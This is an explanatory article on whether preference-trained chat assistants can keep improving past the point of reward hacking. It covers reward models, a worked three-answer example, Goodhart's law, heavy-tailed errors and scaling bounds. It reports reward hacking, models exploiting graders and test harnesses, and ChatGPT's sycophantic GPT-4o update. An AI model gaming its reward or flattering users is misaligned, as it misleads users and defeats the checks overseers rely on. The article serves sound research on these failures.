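# Whether ChatGPT-style assistants can keep improving through preference training past the point of reward hacking

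## How preference training works and where reward hacking begins

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, neural networks that learn to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. Their developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this further training is preference training, in which a person or another model picks the best of two or more answers to the same request, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

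A model produces far too many answers during training for people to judge them all. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on the judgements they have collected, and use its scores in place of human judgements. The score is a useful proxy for quality, but it is sometimes wrong, and training that optimizes it hard enough will exploit its errors. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score rises without the answers getting better. The open question is whether better reward models, several of them combined, or more feedback can let an assistant keep improving past the point where reward hacking begins.

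### From written answers to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Most later work keeps its outline. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts (requests to the model), and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is the reference policy. "Policy" here means the language model in training, seen as a rule that gives every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$.

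The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The main reason to collect data this way is that comparing answers is easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example. Asked who the South African president is, one model gave only the name Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose the Ramaphosa answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious, and the recorded choice does not show which of these differences mattered.

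To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single score for each answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%.

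The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose, $y_l$ the one the rater passed over, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all recorded pairs.

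The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so a reward has no absolute meaning. One score per answer also cannot represent circular preferences, where raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. However, it uses the comparison data more efficiently. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares it with an estimator that learns every pair separately. With $K$ answers and the same number of judgements per pair, the guaranteed error bound is about $\sqrt{K}$ times as large for the separate estimator, because a score pools information about an answer from all the comparisons.

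### Three ways to optimize

The remaining step raises the reward. In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. For InstructGPT this was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update. It ran on about 31,000 further prompts and needed no human labels for them. The usual objective is

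$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the average over the policy's own answers of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the policy equals the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and grows as the policy moves away from it. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The coefficient $\lambda$ (many papers write $\beta$) sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a smaller $\lambda$ lets the policy move further from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to increase its reward.

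Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to mitigate overoptimization, which is when the proxy reward still rises during training while real quality falls. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty should help because it keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was fitted on, where the reward model is accurate. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. The pipeline worked as far as OpenAI took it. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

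The objective has an exact solution, which makes the logic of reward hacking easy to follow:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. As $\lambda$ shrinks, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability.

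Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to do away with the separate reward model. Solved for the reward, the equation gives $r = \lambda \log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda \log Z$. In the Bradley-Terry formula only the difference between two rewards counts, so $Z$, which nobody can compute in practice, cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

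Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with the largest corrections on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. It uses no reinforcement learning and no explicit reward model, but it still fits an implicit one to the same finite set of judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods overoptimize too.

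In best-of-$n$ sampling, the reference policy writes $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. No weights change. The standard formula for how far this selection moves the output from the reference policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. The derivations in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) imply that this is an upper bound, and the true figure can be lower when a single answer has much of the probability.

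### Reward hacking with three answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.49 each and C a probability of 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that C has a lot of, which gives scores of 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. C therefore scores slightly above A, even though it is both the worst answer and the rarest.

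On ordinary data this reward looks excellent. Draw pairs of different answers from the reference policy and it ranks about 92% of them correctly, since nearly all are A against B. Every mistake involves C. Now put the numbers into the formula for the optimal policy and let $\lambda$ shrink:

| $\lambda$ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | KL divergence (nats) | Mean reward | Mean true quality |
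|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| towards 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Early on, the reward rises because A replaces B, which is a real improvement. By $\lambda = 0.035$ there is hardly any B left. The reward can then rise further only if C replaces A, and each replacement raises reward by 0.02 points but lowers quality by 0.5 points. Below a $\lambda$ of about 0.008, the trained policy is worse than the untrained one, although its mean reward has kept rising.

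Best-of-$n$ has the same problem with the same numbers. True quality peaks at 0.844 with four samples, then falls to 0.762 with 16 and 0.537 with 64, because a larger set of samples is more likely to include a C, and best-of-$n$ selects a C whenever there is one.

### The rise, the peak and the fall

To see this in a real system, researchers need a measure of quality that isn't used in training. They call it the gold reward, a stronger or independent score that stands in for true quality. As KL divergence increases, gold reward typically rises steeply, flattens, peaks and then declines, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already found the same shape with human judges, so it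 is not an artefact of that substitution. People at first liked the summaries better as optimization went on, then liked them less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

A developer who watches only the training reward sees none of this. In his lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert stresses that the training metrics of such runs look healthy. He also separates overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning reward, on new prompts as well as old, so Lambert concludes that the fault lies in the measurement and has nothing to do with generalization. That seems only half right, because when a reward model misjudges an unusual answer that it never saw in training, the reward model has failed to generalize, even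 though the policy has not.

### Two kinds of error

The gap between proxy reward and real quality has two parts. Reward-model error is the gap between the reward model's scores and the raters' judgements it was trained to predict. Rater error is the gap between what raters prefer and what is actually better.

Lambert, following a 2023 talk by John Schulman, lists two kinds of reward-model error. Approximation error occurs when the model cannot represent the preferences exactly, and a larger model should reduce it. Estimation error occurs when the model has fitted accidents of its training set, and more comparisons should reduce it. Schulman's remaining item, optimizing too hard, concerns the policy. More comparisons also average out careless mistakes by individual raters, but if most raters share a bias, more data will only teach it to the reward model more exactly. Lambert's example is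 length. Average users prefer longer answers because they seem more thorough and trustworthy, so a reward model that predicts these users perfectly will favour length too.

In Gans's example, answer C's excess score could come from either source. About one in 25 pairs drawn from the reference policy compares C with another answer, so a reward model fitted to a few dozen pairs might have misjudged it. In that case, more comparisons would correct the score. But if the raters like C, for example because it flatters them or hides its mistakes well, another million comparisons will confirm the score.

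The usual accuracy figures for reward models reveal little about reward hacking, as InstructGPT's results show. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of contractors left out of the training with 69.6%. So on typical answers, a reward model predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would. But these figures are averages over ordinary answers, and optimization pushes the assistant toward unusual ones. Agreement also measures only consistency, since two people can agree on the wrong answer. And some disagreement isn't error. Liu and colleagues point out that raters differ in values as well as in expertise and attention, which leaves open whose preferences the reward ought to represent.

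### Other rewards in the mixture

Reward can now come from rubrics and mechanical checks as well as from judgements of which answer is better. For a rubric reward, a language model acting as an AI judge marks each answer against a written list of criteria. A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check, such as whether the final number matches the known solution or the program passes its tests. These categories can overlap. For example, Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model produced the preference judgements themselves, guided by a short written rubric.

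The kind of error depends on the source of the reward. A rubric can leave out something that matters, and the judge applying it can misread an answer. A mechanical check has no rater to flatter, but it misses anything it wasn't written to test. Lambert reports models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

Developers train current assistants on a mixture of these rewards. Open recipes such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 include a DPO stage, and Lambert describes scaled-up reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks as part of current practice. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT sycophantic (prone to telling users what they want to hear), combined several rewards, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. When an assistant improves after training on mixed rewards, the improvement does not by itself show that the preference reward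 was still contributing.

### Three claims about the peak

Someone who holds that better reward models, ensembles or more feedback can "solve" overoptimization may mean any of these:

1. They can move the peak. The policy can go further from the reference policy before quality turns down, and quality is higher when it does.
2. They can remove the peak. Quality never turns down, however hard training pushes on the proxy.
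3. They can soften the decline. Quality still peaks, but further training does less damage.

The three answers show that evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. If extra comparisons lower C's score from 0.64 to 0.63, halving its lead over A, the highest attainable quality rises slightly, from 0.862 to 0.871, and occurs at a smaller $\lambda$. The decline after the peak also becomes much gentler, with quality at $\lambda = 0.005$ rising from 0.555 to 0.784. But the peak remains, because as $\lambda$ goes to zero the policy still comes to give answer C every time, with a quality of 0.4. If C's score instead falls to 0.61, just below A's, the peak disappears and quality rises all the way to 0.9.

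Moving the peak is the least controversial of the three, though it may be expensive. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If that holds, doubling the KL divergence over which optimization keeps improving performance requires squaring the number of comparisons.

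People disagree about whether the peak can be removed. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is a learned model and not a full description of the task. That reason doesn't prove the claim. In the last version of the example, the reward wrongly scores C above the better answer B, yet there is no decline, because the best answer has the highest score. Removing the peak therefore doesn't require a perfect reward, but it does require that no overrated answer, however rare, outscores the best one. This is harder to ensure for a real assistant, which has vastly more than three answers to choose from.

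## What theory says about a ceiling

Nobody can check every answer a real assistant might give to see whether the reward model scores it too highly, so theorists make assumptions about the reward model's errors and work out how selecting for high scores affects quality. Most start from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

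### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which this can happen:

- Regressional: the score is quality plus noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing answers with lucky errors.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds.
- Causal: someone raises the score by a route that bypasses quality, like a teacher who alters the grades.
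- Adversarial: another agent with different goals takes advantage of the measure, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

All four kinds could occur in preference training. Reinforcement learning can make answers longer or more confident without making them better, which is the causal kind. But quality in the three-answer example also peaked under best-of-$n$, so selection alone can produce a decline. Most of the theory concerns the regressional and extremal kinds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares them to interpolation and extrapolation, respectively. Regressional errors occur among familiar cases, while extremal errors occur outside the range where anyone has observed the relationship between proxy and goal, often with little warning.

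### Noise alone never reverses the gains

Let $X$ be the true quality of an answer and $Z$ the error in its score, so that the reward model reports $X + Z$. Suppose that both follow normal distributions with mean zero and that they are independent. Given a score $s$, Bayes' rule makes the probability density of quality $x$ proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-x)^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\right)$$

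The first factor reflects how common answers of quality $x$ are. The second reflects how likely the error is that would lift such an answer to the score $s$. Their product is again a normal curve in $x$, and completing the square gives its centre. With the means put back in, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

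Each extra point of score adds half a point of expected quality if errors and quality have equal variance, and a tenth of a point if the errors' variance is nine times as large. This fraction is never negative, so expected quality keeps rising with the score however noisy the reward model is. Gao and colleagues prove this identity and show that it holds approximately for small bounded errors of any shape, provided that quality is normally distributed. Because the gold reward in their experiments eventually fell, they infer that either the errors broke these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart's law applied.

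Noisy scores increase the number of samples needed to reach a given quality. The highest of $n$ independent normal scores lies about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean when $n$ is large. When error and quality have equal variance, best-of-$n$ therefore needs roughly the square of the number of samples it would need with perfect scores, or about 10,000 noisily scored answers to match the best of 100 perfectly scored ones.

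*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat, by using Bayes' rule to correct the scores. In the example above, the correction multiplies every score by the same fraction. That corrects the estimates of quality but leaves the ranking, and therefore the chosen answer, unchanged. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others, which is likely for a real reward model trained on many answers of one sort and few of another.

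### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens if errors instead have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

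Kwa and colleagues assume that error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail, and that the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter. They prove that if only answers scoring above a cutoff are kept, the average quality of those answers returns to that of unselected answers as the cutoff rises without limit. The score is the sum of quality and error, and when two heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, it is usually because one of them is extreme. Here, the extreme one is much more likely to be the error. Average quality may still rise at first, because a moderately high score can be evidence of quality.

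In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where optimizing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure.

The KL penalty does not reliably help here. Kwa and colleagues show that if scores have a heavy tail, some policy can reach any mean score, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy moves a tiny amount of probability onto answers with huge scores. For example, suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for $t \geq 1$. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand raises the mean error by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. Raising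 the probability of errors above a million to one in a million gives the same increase with only 0.00003 nats. If the errors followed a normal distribution with the same variance, the same increase would require at least 1.5 nats. When quality itself has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference policy also has almost the same mean quality, so the higher score is nearly all error. The proof shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training.

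By contrast, if error and quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by 13.35 nats and raise the mean score by only about 0.02, far less improvement per nat than ordinary selection gives. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$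 possible sequences, and a light tail in the scores only suggests a light tail in the errors.

### Errors that depend on the answer

If reward models have light-tailed errors, something else must explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, perhaps because the features that earn an undeserved score also make an answer worse. They allow for other explanations, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

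It is tempting to think that dependence is harmless as long as the errors average out to zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers of middling quality, between $-1$ and 1, get an error with standard deviation 2, and all others get exactly the right score. The average quality of the answers above a given score comes out as follows:

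| Score cutoff | Share of answers above it | Their mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.41 |

Quality peaks and then loses more than half its gain, even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased. Above a score of 4, middling answers with large upward errors are hundreds of times as common as answers whose quality matches their score. Kwa and colleagues give the limit at extreme cutoffs as zero, but it appears to be 1, because the better middling answers need smaller errors to reach the cutoff and so come to dominate. The correction doesn't change their conclusion that unbiased, light-tailed errors don't guarantee unlimited improvement and can cause a decline.

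Extremal Goodhart is another form of dependence, in which errors grow as answers move away from the training data. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into model insufficiency, where the fitted relationship is a simplification that works only near the data, and change of regime, where the relationship itself is different away from the data. Their example of a change of regime is an instrument that reads too low in winds above its design limit, so the link between measured wind and damage changes at that point.

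Suppose a reward model has seen only answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones really were better. It may give even higher scores to 2,000-word answers, which readers would hate. Another 100,000 comparisons between answers of 50 to 300 words would show the model precisely how length relates to quality in that range, but would give it almost no information about 2,000-word answers. A few hundred comparisons between very long answers might fix the error. So a reward model's accuracy far from the reference policy depends on which answers are compared as well as on how many comparisons there are.

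### Unhackable rewards

Instead of assuming a distribution of errors, one can ask for a guarantee. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi) > J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi')$$

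where $J$ is a policy's expected reward. An unhackable proxy is one for which no such pair exists, so raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that it is almost impossible to achieve an unhackable proxy, meaning one where a policy change that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. If the available policies include every small variation around some policy, an unhackable proxy must either give all the policies the same value or rank them exactly as the true reward does. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets still include every small variation around some policy.

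A proxy can rank every answer correctly and still reward a change that makes the policy worse, because expected reward is a weighted average. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy scores them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The proxy ranks them correctly and overrates only the middle answer, by 0.1. A policy that gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer the other half averages 0.65 on both proxy reward and true quality. Switching to the middle answer every time raises the proxy reward to 0.70 but lowers true quality to 0.60. To rule out every such switch, the proxy must match the true reward up to a shift and a positive rescaling.

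For a finite list of policies, such as ten saved versions of an assistant, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward in a non-trivial way does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem with a correction, which requires that the policies' behaviour does not all lie along a single line. However, nothing ensures that a reward model fitted to comparisons will be such a proxy.

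Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, so developers cannot safely optimize them. They recommended limiting either the optimization or the set of policies. But they also called their definition "arguably too strict", and it is too strict for the question of a ceiling. It counts a reward as hackable if it misranks any two policies, even if training would never lead from one to the other. In one of their examples, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so.

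In the last version of the three-answer example, the reward is hackable because moving from B to C raises the reward and lowers quality, yet optimization never made the policy worse. So although an unhackable reward would guarantee improvement throughout optimization, a hackable reward does not imply that quality will peak, let alone at any particular level.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to what developers worry about, in which reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the policy with lower true reward than the starting policy. In the original three-answer example, that happens only well after quality has begun to fall. This threshold is useful for deciding whether training did harm, but finding out whether training can still improve an assistant requires looking at the earlier point where quality peaks.

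### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT, sets an upper limit on what anyone could gain from $M$ comparisons, whatever reward model they fit.

The model is simple. There is a large stock of possible answers, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. (This $\sigma$ is not the function in the Bradley-Terry formula.) A new prompt makes each answer relevant with probability $p$. Raters compare $M$ pairs, which someone has chosen before knowing the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy picks among relevant answers without any information about their rewards, so on average it gets $\mu$. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way, within an average KL divergence of $K$ nats.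 Its expected gain over the reference policy, $\Delta$, then satisfies

$$\Delta \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two halves, one for each quantity in the minimum.

The half for $K$ uses a general inequality. For any function $f$ and any distributions $P$ and $Q$, the average of $f$ under $P$ is at most $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) + \ln \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. In words, a distribution can concentrate on large values of $f$ only by paying for it in KL divergence. Let $P$ describe the trained policy and $Q$ the reference policy, and let $f$ be $t$ times the amount by which the chosen answer's reward exceeds $\mu$, for some positive number $t$. Under the reference policy that excess is normal, so the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Therefore $t\Delta \leq K + t^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $t$ gives

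$$\Delta \leq \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every $t$. The best choice is $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The half for $M$ counts answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and in this model they provide no information about any other answer, whose expected reward therefore remains $\mu$. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward answer among those that appeared in a comparison and are relevant to the prompt, of which there are at most $2pM$ on average. Let $Z$ now be the excess of that answer's reward over $\mu$, or zero if no relevant answer beats the average. Since the exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials,

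$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \leq \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \leq (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and again choosing the best $t$ gives $\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. Noisy labels leave both halves intact, because noise only removes information.

With $p = 1/2$, the numbers are:

| Comparisons | KL divergence beyond which comparisons are the tighter limit (nats) | Largest possible gain |
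|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 9.2 | 4.3$\sigma$ |
| $10^6$ | 13.8 | 5.3$\sigma$ |
| $10^8$ | 18.4 | 6.1$\sigma$ |

The choice of $p$ has little effect on the limit. With a million comparisons, lowering $p$ from 0.5 to 0.01 reduces the limit from 5.3$\sigma$ to about 4.5$\sigma$. InstructGPT's rankings contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, which puts its limit at about 5$\sigma$ for $p = 1/2$. Multiplying that data by 100 would add less than one standard deviation. Doubling the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so going from 4.3$\sigma$ to 8.6$\sigma$ would mean going from $10^4$ comparisons to $10^{16}$.

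Aouad and colleagues also show that this order of growth is achievable. They choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers in advance, compare every pair, and pick the highest-ranked answer that is relevant to the prompt. With $p = 1/2$ and no limit on KL divergence, this method picks the best of roughly 71, 707 or 7,071 answers for the three sizes in the table, with expected gains of about 2.4$\sigma$, 3.1$\sigma$ and 3.8$\sigma$. Noisy labels reduce the guaranteed gain by a factor that depends on the amount of noise, but don't change how it grows with $M$.

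The construction's reward model scores each answer at its expected gold reward given all the comparisons, so an answer that nobody has compared gets $\mu$. A policy's expected score then equals its expected quality, which means that more optimization can never lower expected quality, and the curve goes flat beyond a certain KL divergence. The finite number of comparisons therefore limits the height of the curve, while the decline comes from scores that are too high for answers with little relevant data. The Bayesian correction helps with these overestimates, and pessimistic training objectives try to prevent them by deliberately lowering uncertain scores. A real reward model's expected score isn't guaranteed to match expected quality, because training only fits the recorded choices and doesn't control how the model extrapolates from them.

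### How the law fits measurements

To test how the peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons $M$, Aouad and colleagues took a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and used it to label 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$.

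The peak rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, up to a constant. Across ten combinations of model size, label noise and optimization method, this formula explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation ($R^2$). Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ explained at most about 57% and 80%, respectively. The experiment is therefore good evidence for steeply diminishing returns.

It is weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well on clean labels (0.990 against 0.992) and slightly better on noisy ones. This isn't surprising, since $\ln M$ only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 over the whole experiment, and a logarithm and its square root look much alike over such a short range. For the two larger proxies, though, the square root fitted better on clean labels by a statistically significant margin. The difference would matter for extrapolation, because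 every hundredfold increase in data adds the same amount of quality under $\ln M$, while each adds less than the one before under $\sqrt{\ln M}$.

The experiment also left out much of actual preference training. No human supplied a label, and nobody trained a policy. Best-of-$n$ selected among existing samples, and the stand-in for reinforcement learning only reweighted those samples by score. Both methods stay close to the reference policy compared with a long training run, since best-of-8,192 is at most about 8 nats away.

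### Where the assumptions are weakest

The least realistic assumption seems to be that answers are independent, so that comparing two of them gives no information about a third that nobody compared. Real reward models are trained because they generalize. If quality depended on a few recognizable features, a moderate number of comparisons could reveal how much each one matters, the model could then rank any number of new answers, and the bound would fail. The proof relies on the same answers turning up again, but the measured peaks came from prompts that shared nothing with the training prompts, so generalization must have produced the gains. The formula still fits, but the proof doesn't explain why. It would be safer to treat the law as an empirical regularity over a 500-fold range of data than as a proven limit on real assistants.

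The square root also depends on the upper tail of the distribution being normal. Aouad and colleagues plotted gold rewards for four prompts, and all the distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. If quality has a maximum, that maximum is a ceiling however much data one has.

In this model, developers also have to choose the comparisons in advance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers often collect data adaptively, using earlier judgements to decide what to ask next. For a single prompt and error-free labels, a knockout tournament finds the best of $M+1$ answers with $M$ comparisons, while comparing every pair covers only about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. Adaptive collection could therefore bring developers much closer to the upper limit, but it wouldn't remove the logarithm from this model, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers.

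*Consequentialist objectives and catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic result with a related model. As Aouad and colleagues summarize it, the paper considers an agent that optimizes an objective over a very large space of outcomes, and finds that the agent performs catastrophically with high probability. This is compatible with Aouad and colleagues' own result, which limits how much even the best possible use of comparisons can help. In their model, an answer chosen without any data is merely average in expectation. Neither the limit on comparisons nor the flat curve under ideal scores implies that optimizing an ordinary, flawed objective is safe.

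### Errors that the raters share

All of these comparisons come from the gold reward, with at most random noise added, so the theory leaves out consistent rater error. To include it, suppose raters judge each answer by $R + B$, where $R$ is its gold reward and $B$ is a fixed bias, such as the appeal of flattery. Comparisons then provide information only about the sum, not about $R$ or $B$ separately.

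In the mildest case, $B$ is normal, independent of $R$ and has the same variance. The regressional identity then applies to the raters, and half of any gain in $R + B$ is real. The limit for a million comparisons falls from 5.3$\sigma$ to 3.7$\sigma$. More comparisons would still improve the assistant, but the limit would be reduced by about 30% however many were collected. If $B$ has a heavy tail, or is largest for answers that are actually bad, quality can peak and then fall, as in the earlier examples. Larger reward models and ensembles wouldn't prevent that, because they are also trained to predict what the raters prefer.

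Theory sets no fixed ceiling for reward-model error. Developers can push the peak in answer quality further out by collecting more comparisons, though the number needed rises extremely fast. In principle, they could also avoid the decline by giving suitably modest scores to answers the reward model is uncertain about. None of this applies to rater error, which requires better judgements or a different source of reward. How much each kind of error contributes to the decline in practice has to be measured.

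## Experiments that use a model in place of human judgement

Tracing how quality rises and falls during optimization takes very many judgements, because researchers need new ones at every stage and for every reward model they compare. Paying people to make them would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human raters, which made it cheap enough to measure whole curves and fit formulas to them. Later researchers have reused the design with bigger models.

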